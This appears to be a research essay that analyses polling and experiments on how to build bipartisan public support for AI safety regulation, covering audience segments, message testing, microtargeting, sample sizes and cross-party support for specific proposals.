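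The survey used online volunteers and took place a year and a half before the release of ChatGPT. The researchers classed about a quarter of the volunteers as inattentive, but removing them made little difference to the results. The relationship between values and opinion may have changed less since then than the levels of support, but it needs a new test now that politicians regularly argue about AI.

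### Dividing conservatives

One starting point is a newer political segmentation by Pew Research Center (2026), which divided US adults into groups based on a November 2025 survey. Two of the groups, No Apologies Right and Faith First Conservatives, together make up 21% of the public. Conservative Republicans who firmly support President Trump dominate both, so an ordinary poll that reports results for conservative Republicans would combine the two groups.

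The typology sorts people by politics, so inferring from the name that Faith First Conservatives have religious objections to AI would be a guess. A pollster could find out by asking the typology's questions and a set of AI questions in the same survey. A sample of 1,000 would include about 210 people from the two groups. If they were split evenly, each group would have a margin of error of about ±10 points before weighting, so the pollster would need to recruit extra conservatives.

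People's own words can help researchers choose which AI questions to ask. For its *Focus Poll* (2026), the polling firm Slingshot Strategies had 1,087 US adults speak their answers into a microphone in March and April 2026, then transcribed and sorted them. The largest group, at 33%, was "concerned but mixed", and common worries included lack of regulation, job losses and misinformation. Sorting replies to one question doesn't produce a full segmentation, but a researcher could collect spoken answers from several hundred Republicans and turn their recurring disagreements into paired statements, such as "I distrust Washington more" and "I distrust the technology companies more".

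### How to validate a segment

Researchers should first check that a segment reappears in a new sample. They sort the new respondents using the old definitions, build segments again from the new answers alone, and compare the two results. Rafe and colleagues recovered their four classes after leaving out each question in turn, which is encouraging, but they used the same respondents every time.

Segment membership should also predict something the researcher didn't use to build the segments, such as whether people click a link to write to their senator. If it predicts this no better than age, sex and party do, the segments add little.

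Interviewing the same people again can test whether they stay in the same class. Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 5,119 members of its panel about AI in February. If that survey repeated enough of the nine questions, members who also answered in 2024 could be classified twice. With classes of the sizes that Rafe and colleagues found, random assignment would put 31% of people in the same class both times. Rafe and colleagues estimate that their method classifies only about 89% of people correctly, so two rounds would put people in the same class only about 80% of the time even if nobody changed. A result near 75% would therefore show very good stability, while one near 40% would mean that the classes mostly capture passing moods.

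Finally, a campaign needs a short set of questions to identify which group a person belongs to, because few people will answer fifteen questions at the door. Researchers who divided Americans into six audiences on climate change developed such a set. To make one for AI, a researcher would pick the four or five questions that best predict group membership, then test them on people whose answers were not used to choose them.

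Members of small segments are hard to identify with a short quiz. Suppose a quiz correctly flags 80% of a segment's members and wrongly flags 10% of everyone else. If the segment is 5% of the public, the average size when there are twenty segments, then out of 1,000 people the quiz flags 40 members and 95 others, so only 30% of those flagged belong. For a class as large as the Concerned Pragmatists, about 86% of those flagged would belong. The campaign should also compare the quiz with a single direct question about the rule it wants. If that question identifies willing callers just as well, the campaign doesn't need the segments to find them.

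## Match the message to the audience

A campaign that has found a receptive audience still has to choose its message. Someone might support an audit law because of layoffs, because a chatbot harmed a child, or because a model could help build a weapon. Trippenbach and colleagues tested which reasons Americans find most compelling. On October 20 and 21, 2025, they showed 1,063 online respondents 18 messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction, and existential risk (the possibility that AI could end humanity).

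### Ranking messages against each other

Each respondent answered 15 questions. Each question showed four of the 18 messages, chosen at random, and the respondent picked the most and least compelling. This method, called maximum difference scaling (MaxDiff), avoids acquiescence bias, as other forced-choice methods do.

The simplest way to score a message is

score = (times chosen best − times chosen worst) ÷ times shown

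Each of the 1,063 respondents answered 15 questions with four messages per question, so messages appeared 63,780 times in total, or about 3,543 times each. If respondents chose a message as best 1,200 times and as worst 700 times, its score would be (1,200 − 700) ÷ 3,543, or 0.14. Scores can range from −1, for a message that everyone always chose as worst, to 1, for a message that everyone always chose as best.

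Messages about jobs did best on average, and messages about children also did well. Messages about weapons scored modestly. Respondents were more likely to reject messages about inequality, mental health and existential risk, and those about existential risk did worst.

Weapons messages appealed mainly to Trump voters and the oldest respondents, though they didn't necessarily beat jobs messages in those groups. People aged 25 to 34 responded most to inequality messages. Existential risk ranked last or second to last in most groups but fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24, so the claim in the paper's abstract that the theme was weakest "across all demographics" is too strong. A sample this size would include only about 120 people that young, too few to establish an exact ranking.

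Trippenbach and colleagues attribute the weakness of existential risk as a message to three psychological tendencies. People avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and engage less with dangers they can't connect to their own lives. The researchers acknowledge that they inferred these explanations from research on other subjects and have no direct experimental evidence that they apply to AI.

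Three messages are also a small sample of what a campaign could say about a theme. The mental health average was low mostly because of one message, about someone whose AI therapist made them doubt what was real. Without it, the theme would have scored about zero. Different messages about extinction might also have done better.

The test had no control group, so it can't show whether the messages changed anyone's opinion. An earlier paper, *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues*, reports that people often like persuasive messages, but liking a message more doesn't necessarily change their attitudes. The test also didn't measure whether people acted. In focus groups, people cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected their own employment to politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. The theme with the highest score may therefore be a poor way to get people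 to call a senator.

The low score for existential risk can be consistent with the AI Policy Institute's finding that more than 80% of voters agree with statements about keeping AI under human control, because those voters could agree with every statement they saw. In a MaxDiff test, an extinction message would score −1 if everyone found it convincing but slightly less so than the three messages beside it.

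Human control of AI can be a popular goal even if extinction is a weak opening argument for it. People can want human control without believing that extinction is likely, just as they can want a smoke alarm without expecting a house fire.

### Messages about children

Children's safety seems to be the theme most likely to appeal to both parties. In May 2025, Echelon Insights surveyed 1,022 voters for Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that advises families about media and technology. *New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban* (2025) reports that 93% of voters and 95% of Republicans were concerned about children seeing highly sexualized AI-generated content. Asked to choose an approach, 86% preferred to focus on protecting children and teenagers from online dangers, and 7% preferred to generally avoid regulation for the sake of growth and innovation.

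Few people would tell a pollster that they don't mind children seeing such material, so these figures are close to the highest a poll could find. They also aren't evidence of support for rules on frontier models.

The same poll gives some indication of how much mentioning children can help. Half of Republicans opposed including a provision in the Senate budget bill that would have stopped states from regulating AI for ten years, and 31% supported it. But when the question gave the possible rollback of protections for children as a reason, 68% of Republicans said Congress should not prohibit state rules. Among all voters, opposition was 59% on the plain question and 70% on the one about children.

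The mention of children may not explain all of the 18-point difference among Republicans. One question was about what belonged in a particular budget bill, while the other was about whether Congress should block state rules at all. Common Sense Media was leading a coalition of 77 organizations against the ban, so it had a reason to test favorable wording. A split-sample experiment could isolate the effect of mentioning children.

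### Does talk of extinction distract people?

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tests some critics' objection that talking about extinction draws attention away from harms AI already causes. In three online experiments in February, May and June 2024, Hoes and Gilardi randomly divided 9,300 Americans and 1,500 Britons into four groups. Three groups each read five headlines with short introductions on one topic: AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits. The control group read none.

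The headlines about existential risk made people more likely to think AI could cause a catastrophe. The increase was 0.28 points on a five-point scale in February and 0.25 in June, or about 6% to 7% of the scale's range. All groups still thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

The effects on concern about immediate harms were mixed. In February, people who read about existential risk rated AI as 0.18 points more capable of causing immediate harms than the control group did. In May, they rated the impact of those harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, as we would expect if extinction stories were a distraction. That result narrowly missed statistical significance after the researchers adjusted for testing many hypotheses (p = 0.051), and the larger June experiment found no such effect. The paper's title slightly overstates the findings, but a large distraction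 effect looks unlikely.

The experiments don't show whether institutions get distracted. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the findings leave open what happens to agendas, funding, expertise and regulators' attention. Even if voters can worry about two things at once, a congressional committee can hold only a limited number of hearings.

However, critics who make the institutional argument need evidence of cause and effect. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) takes up the claim that talk of extinction distracts by increasing hype and investment in AI. It suggests a simpler explanation, in which ChatGPT attracted the investment and the investment made people more worried about extinction.

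### A real incident as evidence

The evidence a warning offers may affect how believable it seems. In July and August 2026, the research firm Engagious ran dial tests with groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women, who turned a dial up or down as they listened to a script. According to Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), the July script cited warnings from the heads of leading AI companies as a reason to worry about catastrophic risks. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't.

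In August, Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with a simple account of the Hugging Face break-in. Most participants hadn't heard of it, and many were horrified. Catastrophic risks that had sounded like fearmongering in July now seemed plausible.

This fits how Trippenbach and colleagues explain extinction's low score. They argue that the 1983 television film *The Day After* changed opinion about nuclear war because viewers already knew about Hiroshima and the destruction of the Second World War. If so, a real AI incident should make catastrophe easier to imagine. They ran their test nine months before the break-in, so existential risk might score better today.

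But Engagious also changed other parts of the script. In the August version, it acknowledged that AI risk sounds like Hollywood science fiction and replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber with the claim that AI is dehumanizing. No group heard the same script without the break-in, so the size of the break-in's effect is unknown.

The groups also reacted differently to the proposed solutions. Conservatives distrusted bureaucracy and were more open to specific rules than to "more regulation". Some conservative men worried that American rules would not restrain China, and most of those who did supported a binding international agreement. Some liberals doubted that companies would obey the rules or that the government would enforce them competently. A message for conservatives might therefore explain what an auditor may and may not do, while one for liberals might explain the penalties.

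In July, participants supported all six policies that Engagious described, including incident reports and a shutdown requirement, whether or not they worried about future catastrophes. Advocates of those policies may not need to convince people that AI could cause extinction. Engagious also tested a script in favor of rapid AI development, which promised dramatic gains in health, food production and the economy, but participants found it weak. A real industry campaign might choose more modest arguments about costs or competition.

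### From concern to action

The best evidence on action comes from Britain. In March 2026, Social Change Lab, which studies social movements, ran a randomized trial in which 3,467 British adults read about harms from AI. An online essay, *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* (2026), reports the results on the trial's index of willingness to act:

| Type of harm | Index score |
|---|---|
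| Environmental harm | 100 |
| Jobs | 58 |
| Relationships | 38 |
| Human extinction | 14 |

By the end of the trial, more than a quarter of participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation. The index doesn't show how much more likely people were to sign after reading about one harm than another, so a harm that scored 100 didn't necessarily draw seven times as many signatures as one that scored 14.

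The British trial and the American message test both suggest that extinction is a weak appeal, but they disagree about jobs. Part of the reason may be that Trippenbach and colleagues tested no environmental messages, so that theme could not rank first. The studies also measured different outcomes in different countries. According to the essay, the United States has no comparable study with a representative sample, so American campaigns should treat the British ranking as a set of ideas to test.

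Anger was the only emotion that predicted action in the trial, but this is a correlation. People who already disliked technology companies may have been both angrier and more willing to sign.

Moving people emotionally doesn't guarantee that they will act. Powdthavee, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 1,654 American parents to read a factual report on climate change, an AI-generated letter from an unspecified person in the future, or a similar letter framed as coming from their own future child. Both letters increased concern for future generations, but neither had a detectable effect on support for climate policy or donations to an environmental charity. With about 550 people per group, the experiment could have missed a small effect. Still, a focus group's strong emotional response to a message about children could fail to predict whether people will call Congress.

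### How much targeting adds

A campaign can send everyone its best message or different messages to different people. Tappin, Wittenberg and colleagues compared these strategies in 2022 (*Quantifying the potential persuasive returns to political microtargeting*, 2023). MIT News' *Study* describes how they did it.

More than 23,000 people first took part in a test of video ads about an immigration bill and universal basic income. A control group received only basic information, while everyone else watched one of many ads. The researchers used the results to train a model that predicted which ad would work best on which people. They then showed more than 5,000 people either basic information, a random ad, the best single ad, or the ad the model picked for them.

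Ads targeted by one trait, such as party, were up to 70% more persuasive than the best single ad. At 70%, a targeted ad would raise support by about 5 points if the best single ad raised it by 3. Targeting by more traits, up to four, did not make the ads more persuasive. The advantage of targeting varied considerably between the two policies and was smaller in another experiment that simulated a less common kind of campaign.

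Other experiments found no advantage from tailoring messages. In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, messages that GPT-4 tailored to readers' traits moved opinion by 4.83 points, while untailored messages moved it by 6.20. The difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.226). *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* also reports no evidence that customized messages work better than a single generic one. Tappin and colleagues may have got a different result because their model was trained on real responses, while GPT-4 had to predict what would appeal to each reader without them.

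Hackenburg and Margetts, who ran the GPT-4 experiment, expect other experiments to find an advantage for tailored messages. Their *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024) points out that they tested only one AI model with one way of prompting it.

*The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* does report a small advantage for ads matched to people's personalities. It estimates that matching would persuade about 2,490 more people out of every 100,000 who see the ads. But that estimate comes from ratings of how persuasive the ads seemed, so it has the same weakness as the MaxDiff test.

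This is a good reason for an AI safety campaign to test several messages with Republicans and Democrats and, at most, use a different one for each party. Little evidence supports paying for detailed personal data.

### The dispute over everyday harms

Trippenbach and colleagues recommend starting with everyday harms such as lost jobs and harm to children. They argue that public demand for action on these harms can create institutions that also limit catastrophic risks. For example, anger about suicides linked to chatbots could lead to mandatory safety testing, independent audits, liability rules and whistleblower protections, which would also help against more dangerous systems. As an illustration rather than a prediction, they point to how concerns about air quality, wildlife and energy came together as environmental policy.

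*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* gives a British example. After Molly Russell's death, her father spoke publicly about the harmful content that Instagram's algorithm had shown her. Parliament later passed the Online Safety Act, which created broad duties for online platforms, and the government has since extended it to AI chatbots. The essay suggests that rules on everyday harms will grow into oversight of frontier models, but calls this the "least proven claim" in its argument.

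On the other hand, Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that a campaign about everyday harms could stall at age restrictions on chatbots, parental controls or symbolic bans, which would calm the public without giving regulators new abilities. For example, Character.AI, which runs a companion chatbot, barred users under 18 from open-ended chats after lawsuits over teenagers' deaths. That change may protect children, but it didn't require anyone to audit a frontier model. Trippenbach and colleagues add that opponents might organize against the campaign and dismiss AI risk as a moral panic.

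California's record is consistent with either view. In 2025 its legislature passed both a law on companion chatbots and its frontier AI law. Concern about children may have spread to catastrophic risk, but the frontier law evidently had supporters of its own, because the legislature had passed a stronger frontier bill the year before, which the governor vetoed.

An advocate who starts with everyday harms should ask from the beginning for a law that gives an agency expert staff and the right to examine any model, instead of hoping that legislators will broaden a narrow law later. A test for whether a chatbot encourages a teenager to harm himself won't reveal whether the model can hack into a bank, but an agency with that staff and authority could test for both.

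The right argument may also depend on who is listening. ControlAI, an advocacy group with a team of three, used the risk of extinction to persuade more than a hundred British parliamentarians to publicly support AI safety measures. A legislator who agrees to a meeting has more time for a long argument than someone scrolling past an ad. Trippenbach and colleagues studied the general public, so their results are weak evidence of what works in a private meeting.

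A campaign can also use both kinds of argument. Engagious recommends starting with present problems, then describing the Hugging Face break-in, then raising possible future catastrophes, and finally proposing specific rules. This order lets a campaign begin with what people already care about without hiding where the argument leads.

### What an honest targeted message requires

Suppose a parent signs a petition after reading about a chatbot that encouraged a teenager's suicide. If the bill behind the petition only requires audits for cyberattack and biological weapons risks, the campaign has misled that parent, even if every sentence in its message was true. To be honest with the parent, the campaign would have to say that the bill doesn't regulate what chatbots tell children, and it would probably need a different opening.

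A campaign can give different audiences different reasons to support the same bill. It might emphasize weapons to veterans and attacks on hospitals to nurses. But every version of the message should give the same account of what the bill does, what it would cost and who is paying for the campaign. Publishing all the versions on one page would let reporters and opponents check for contradictions.

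*Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* (Carrella, Simchon and colleagues, 2025) reports three studies in which targeted ads kept a persuasive advantage even when a pop-up warned people about the targeting. A disclosure label therefore can't make up for a misleading message.

Advocates also have a practical reason not to rely on very fine targeting. *Nano-targeting or mass appeal* (2025), a paper on climate campaigns, concludes that such targeting mainly helps opponents, because they can show each person only the policies that person dislikes. Supporters of an AI bill would have to defend all of it, while an industry campaign against it could warn small businesses about paperwork and national security voters about China.

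Campaigns should be equally careful with frightening incidents. The Hugging Face break-in doesn't show how likely human extinction is, and campaigns that cite it when warning about extinction should say that the future risk is uncertain.

### A minimal test

A basic test of two messages needs three groups. Everyone reads the same short, neutral description of an audit bill. One group reads nothing else, another also reads a message about everyday harms, and the third also reads one about catastrophic risk. The two messages should have the same length and speaker, since an endorsement from a party leader could change opinions by itself.

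All three groups then answer the same question about the bill, with "not sure" as an option, and receive a link to a real petition. Boffa, Levi and colleagues (2026) measured Change.org signatures in an experiment on AI and jobs with 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy, so this measure can work at a large scale. Researchers running the test should also ask participants what they think the bill would do. If many people who read about everyday harms think an audit bill would stop layoffs, the message is misleading and needs rewriting.

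The number of people needed in each group is approximately

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the shares of people who support the bill in the two groups being compared. The 7.85 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size, with a 5% chance of a false alarm if there is no difference.

For a realistic effect, *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* reports changes in attitude equivalent to 2.5 to 4 percentage points. If 60% of the control group supports the bill and a message raises that to 64%, then

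n = 7.85 × (0.24 + 0.2304) ÷ 0.04² ≈ 2,300

Three groups of that size would take about 6,900 people. Smaller differences require many more.

| What the test should detect | People needed per group |
|---|---|
| A message raises support from 60% to 64% | 2,300 |
| A message raises support from 60% to 62.5% | 6,000 |
| One message produces 64% support and another 62.5% | 16,200 |
| A message raises the share who email a senator from 2% to 3% | 3,800 |

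Testing which of two effective messages is better takes far more participants than testing whether either works. A small organization could use a MaxDiff test to narrow 18 messages to two, then run an experiment to see whether those two change opinions. It shouldn't discard every message about catastrophic risk at the MaxDiff stage, because a low rank there doesn't show that a message fails to persuade.

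Dividing a small sample among many messages is a common mistake. In *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, a Manifund proposal for research on AI messages, Social Change Lab planned to recruit about 1,600 people for experiments with eight groups, which would put at most 200 people in each. If a quarter of the comparison group signed a petition, a message would have to raise that share by about 13 percentage points for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

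Comparing parties also requires large samples. To measure a 4-point effect among Republicans, a campaign needs about 2,300 Republicans per group. If the parties are equally represented, showing that a message works 4 points better with Republicans than with Democrats takes about four times as many people in total as detecting a 4-point effect in the whole population.

Asking people about a related policy beforehand can reduce the cost, because researchers can then adjust for existing opinions. If the earlier and later answers have a correlation of 0.7, the sample can be about half as large. Asking about the bill itself beforehand is riskier, since some people may repeat their first answer to seem consistent.

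Online ads are a cheaper way to reach a large sample. *Tell don't ask* describes a randomized trial with more than 350,000 Facebook users in three British cities. Researchers worked with the climate group Extinction Rebellion to test which ads got people to click on links to local talks, and found that telling people to attend worked better than asking them. An AI safety group could run a similar trial with links to a petition, then ask the signers a month later to call their senator about the bill.

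## Compare proposals by their support in both parties

An advocacy group that can afford only one campaign can compare how much support each proposal has in both parties. In June 2026, 72% of Democrats and 72% of Republicans told the AI Policy Institute they supported a bill requiring safety tests before companies release the most powerful AI systems. Only 55% of Democrats and 49% of Republicans supported working with other countries on shared safety standards. A legislator from either party could vote for the testing bill with the support of most of their party's voters, but a Republican couldn't count on majority support for shared standards.

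The cross-party floor makes this comparison simple. It is a proposal's support in whichever party supports it less:

cross-party floor = min(Democratic support, Republican support)

The floor, meaning support in the less supportive party, is 72% for the testing bill and 49% for shared standards. Overall support can hide low support in one party. If the parties are equally large, a proposal with 95% support in one and 45% in the other averages 70%, the same as a proposal with 70% in both, but its floor is 25 points lower.

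A campaign can compare proposals in five steps:

1. Record support, opposition and "not sure" for each party, with independents' answers beside them.
2. Take the lower party's support as the floor.
3. Find a version of the question that includes the strongest objection, and see whether the floor stays above half.
4. Do the same with a version that states a cost, such as slower progress or higher prices.
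5. See what happens when respondents can choose a different policy instead.

No single poll covers all five steps for a frontier AI rule, so a campaign will have to combine several polls or run its own.

### Eight proposals with an objection attached

The AI Policy Institute asked eight support-or-oppose questions that each gave an argument on both sides, which makes their floors reasonably comparable.

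| Proposal | Democrats | Republicans | Floor | Independents | Objection that respondents read |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety tests before release | 72% | 72% | 72% | 69% | Slower innovation, too much government control |
| Protection for whistleblowers at AI companies | 68% | 70% | 68% | 69% | Lawsuits, leaks of company secrets |
| A legal basis for the federal AI testing office | 67% | 66% | 66% | 57% | Bureaucracy, government influence over the industry |
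| Cybersecurity requirements for AI developers | 65% | 71% | 65% | 74% | Compliance costs, slower development |
| Formal safety review before release | 64% | 66% | 64% | 65% | Red tape, slower innovation, government control |
| Export controls on AI software and hardware | 61% | 72% | 61% | 59% | Lost competitiveness, rival industries abroad |
| Government testing for national security risks | 56% | 65% | 56% | 56% | Government influence, slower development |
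| Shared safety standards with other countries | 55% | 49% | 49% | 60% | Foreign influence, an advantage for China |

The poll included about 350 people from each party, so floors a few points apart are effectively tied. The testing bill clearly has a higher floor than government testing or shared standards, but the order of the proposals in between could easily change in another poll.

Democrats were the less supportive party on five of the eight proposals, so Republicans aren't always harder to win over. Part of the reason may again be President Trump, since the questions about government testing and formal review described work by his administration. Democratic support was 16 points higher for the testing bill than for government testing. But the bill would make companies run the tests, while the other question was about tests by government experts, so some Democrats may have preferred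 testing by companies.

The floor also doesn't measure opposition. Among Democrats, 28% opposed government testing, while 15% opposed the testing bill. Among Republicans, 49% supported shared standards, 33% opposed them, and 18% were unsure. A floor below half can therefore mean that many people are undecided, which poses a different problem for a campaign than a hostile majority does.

Respondents were told that the whistleblower bill was bipartisan and that its sponsors were Republican Chuck Grassley and Democrat Chris Coons, which could have raised support in both parties. The testing office, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, currently exists only by executive action, and 29% of independents weren't sure whether Congress should give it a legal basis. In a district where independents decide elections, their 57% support may matter more than the 66% floor.

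### Support after hearing both sides

The University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation tests support more rigorously than a survey that includes only a sentence of criticism. It briefs respondents on each proposal, then asks them to rate how convincing they find several arguments for and against it before they say whether they favor it. Experts from both sides of the debate review the material first, according to the program's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

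The program used this method with 1,202 adults in July and August 2025. One proposal would require government-approved tests for new AI programs that make important decisions about people, such as who gets a loan or a job. Respondents read five arguments for the tests and five against them. The Program for Public Consultation's *Americans on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives the full wording. The most convincing objection was that federal bureaucrats could build their own political bias into the tests. Seventy-three percent of Republicans and 69% of Democrats thought it had some merit.

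Even so, 84% of Republicans and 81% of Democrats favored the proposal, so at least 57% of Republicans (73 + 84 − 100) found the objection convincing but favored the tests anyway.

Respondents also rated how acceptable each proposal was from 0 to 10, with 5 meaning "just tolerable". For the tests, 76% of Republicans and 70% of Democrats gave a rating above 5. Counting only ratings above 5, instead of everyone who favors a proposal, leaves out people who merely tolerate it. This lowers the floor for the tests by 11 points, to 70%, and the floor for government audits of programs already in use from 78% to 72%.

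The Maryland floor for testing looks about nine points higher than the AI Policy Institute's, but the difference may come from the institute's "not sure" option. The Maryland survey had no such option, and almost everyone chose "favor" or "oppose". If we leave out the institute's unsure respondents, support for its testing bill is 84% among Republicans and 83% among Democrats, nearly the same as Maryland's 84% and 81%. The surveys covered different kinds of AI, so the match could be a coincidence. Even so, a campaign should not compare floors from surveys with and without a "not sure" option, because leaving out unsure respondents raises the floor.

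In February 2026 the Program for Public Consultation surveyed another 2,509 adults. Its *Common Ground 2026* (2026) reports the results by party, and this table shows them beside the 2025 figures.

| Proposal | 2025: Democrats / Republicans | 2025 floor | 2026: Democrats / Republicans | 2026 floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government tests for new decision-making AI | 81% / 84% | 81% | 82% / 78% | 78% |
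| Government audits of decision-making AI in use | 78% / 82% | 78% | 77% / 73% | 73% |
| Disclosure of training data to the government | 76% / 77% | 76% | — | — |
| Labels on deepfakes (realistic AI-made fakes) | 81% / 83% | 81% | 88% / 89% | 88% |
| Ban on deepfakes in campaign ads | 78% / 83% | 78% | 83% / 85% | 83% |
| Treaty banning weapons that fire without a human decision | 77% / 75% | 75% | 82% / 81% | 81% |
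| New federal agency for AI | — | — | 85% / 79% | 79% |
| Treaty regulating large-scale AI programs | — | — | 82% / 78% | 78% |

The 2026 figures are a weaker test of support because respondents weren't given a list of objections to consider. In that year's state and district surveys, the Program for Public Consultation's *Common Ground in the Battleground?* (2026), they got only a short introduction before choosing "favor or oppose". Support was higher than in 2025 for some proposals and lower for others, so the comparison doesn't show that the arguments consistently pushed opinion in one direction. Opinions may also have changed between the surveys for other reasons.

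Between May and June, the program asked 19,564 adults in 11 competitive states and 28 competitive House districts the same questions. Every proposal had majority support in both parties in every state and district. Support was lowest for audits, at 59% in both the least supportive group of Democrats and the least supportive group of Republicans. Because these are the lowest results from 39 places, many with only about 400 respondents, they are partly due to chance, and actual support in those places is probably somewhat higher.

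These surveys have three limits for anyone working on frontier AI:

- **Subject:** The tests and audits would cover AI that decides on loans, hiring or insurance. Checking whether such a program treats older applicants fairly wouldn't show whether a frontier model can help someone build a weapon. The treaty on large-scale AI is closer to frontier AI policy.
- **Independents:** In 2025, 63% of independents favored the tests, 18 points below the floor. Only 53% of them had read or heard at least "some" about recent AI developments, compared with more than 70% in each party.
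- **Choice of questions:** The program chose its 2026 questions because earlier surveys had found majorities for them in both parties. The high number of bipartisan results is therefore no surprise.

Results on other subjects are a useful benchmark. The Program for Public Consultation's *Common Ground in the Battlegrounds?* (2026) found that 79% of Democrats and 76% of Republicans favored a government-run health insurance plan that anyone could buy. That proposal has a higher floor than AI audits, yet Republicans in Congress have long opposed such a plan. When a survey leaves out objections, legislators can learn little from a high floor about how their voters would react during a political fight.

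### What people would give up

Gallup asked adults to weigh AI safety rules against faster development in a 2025 survey with the Special Competitive Studies Project, an organization that works on technology and national security. *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, by Vigers and Lall, reports that 80% wanted the government to maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if AI capabilities developed more slowly. Only 9% preferred the fastest possible development with fewer rules. Support for maintaining the rules was 88% among Democrats and 79% among both Republicans and independents.

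In the same survey, 79% also said it was important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. At least 59% (80 + 79 − 100) must therefore have wanted both a technological lead and safety rules that might slow AI development. They may have expected the lead to be large enough to allow for some delay, or they may not have thought about the conflict.

However, respondents could not tell whether "more slowly" meant a month or ten years, or whether they would notice the delay. The question also asked about maintaining rules without naming any, so someone could have been thinking of data privacy. A better question for an audit bill would specify what the audits would cost a company, who might end up paying, and how long they could delay a new model.

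In a May 2026 Fox News poll on a broader question, the lowest level of support in any party group was similar. The poll found that 77% of Republicans, 82% of independents and 83% of Democrats wanted regulation to put protecting the public ahead of promoting innovation.

Support can be lower when a question is less specific. In the Vanderbilt University poll that Axios reported, the floor for regulating AI in general was 56%, well below the floors for most of the specific rules in the AI Policy Institute's survey. A person who distrusts "regulation" may still support a safety test, but without Vanderbilt's full wording, we can't tell how much of the difference comes from the word "regulation."

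Some polls don't report results by party. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) gives figures for 1,690 adults surveyed in June. Independent review of the most powerful systems had 89% support, as did public disclosure of safety-test results, and 80% would let the federal government block the release of a risky system. A campaign can still calculate the lowest support that a party could have, by assuming that every opponent in the country belongs to it:

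lowest possible support = 1 − (1 − overall support) ÷ party's share of adults

If 30% of adults are Republicans, then at least 63% of Republicans support disclosure (1 − 0.11 ÷ 0.30 = 0.63). The minimum for the power to block a release is only 33%. Actual support is probably much higher, but only disclosure and independent review have enough overall support to guarantee a majority in a party of that size, ignoring sampling error.

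The answers also depended on how much power the government would have. When Verasight asked who should generally have the final say in a safety dispute between the government and AI companies, 49% chose the government, 16% chose the companies and 35% weren't sure. Some people who would let the government stop a system already found to be risky may not want it to settle every disagreement about risk.

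### How the alternative changes the answer

The AI Policy Institute's respondents preferred mandatory standards to a temporary ban on more powerful systems (66% to 21%), but a ban to no regulation (63% to 17%). The same order held in both parties:

| Choice | Democrats | Republicans | Floor for the winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standards over no regulation | 82% to 7% | 77% to 9% | 77% |
| Standards over a ban | 64% to 26% | 69% to 18% | 64% |
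| A ban over no regulation | 73% to 11% | 56% to 24% | 56% |

Among both Democrats and Republicans, mandatory standards beat each of the other two policies in a one-to-one contest, which makes them a Condorcet winner in voting theory. This is stronger evidence of agreement than a high figure on one question, because it doesn't depend on which of the other two policies the pollster chose as the opponent. The result covers only these three policies, which didn't include, for example, voluntary standards.

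When the institute did ask about voluntary review by the government, 70% of Democrats and 62% of Republicans preferred required review. Across the institute's group of eight questions about federal oversight, the floor ranged from 56% to 77%. Overall, a majority of respondents in each party preferred some form of federal oversight, though 56% is too close to half to be certain.

The results also give AI companies a reason to accept some rules. More than half of each party's respondents would have picked a ban over nothing if Congress rejected mandatory standards and left only those two choices. A company that fights every proposal could therefore leave its critics with only a ban to support, which is the policy the company likes least. The question mentioned no drawbacks, so actual support for a ban might fall once people heard what they would lose.

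Voters' views on data centers show the same effect, though less clearly. When the alternative was data centers with no rules on AI, 57% of voters chose to ban new data centers in their community. When the alternative was data centers whose AI systems had to follow safety rules, only 38% chose the ban and 47% chose the regulated data centers. Support for the ban fell from 63% to 44% among Democrats and from 49% to 29% among Republicans.

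Regulated data centers have a floor of 72% when the alternative is unregulated ones, with 72% of Democrats and 76% of Republicans preferring them. When the alternative is a ban, the floor drops to 44%. Democrats split evenly, 44% to 44%, while Republicans favored regulated data centers by 54% to 29%. The 72% figure does not by itself show that Democrats accept local data centers, because respondents to that question could not choose to keep them out.

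The regulated option also combined safety requirements, transparency and protection against extreme risks with job protections such as retraining, and some respondents may have cared only about the jobs. The question didn't mention electricity bills or water, so the answers can't show whether safety rules would satisfy people worried about those.

### Where the parties differ

International cooperation produces some of the largest differences between polls, and in some of them the parties are far apart.

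| Choice or proposal | Democrats | Republicans | Floor | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A treaty regulating large-scale AI programs | 82% | 78% | 78% | Program for Public Consultation |
| Shared safety standards, after an argument about China | 55% | 49% | 49% | AI Policy Institute |
| Coordinating with other countries over acting independently | About 60% | About 40% | About 40% | Fox News |
| Developing AI with a broad group of allies over a smaller group or working alone | 58% | 30% | 30% | Vigers and Lall |

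The proposals themselves account for only part of the 29-point difference between the floors for a treaty and for shared standards. Leaving out unsure respondents raises support for shared standards to 66% among Democrats and 60% among Republicans, which removes about 11 points of the difference. Some of the rest is probably due to the objection respondents read, which said that agreements could give foreign governments influence over American companies and slow the United States while China continued without restrictions.

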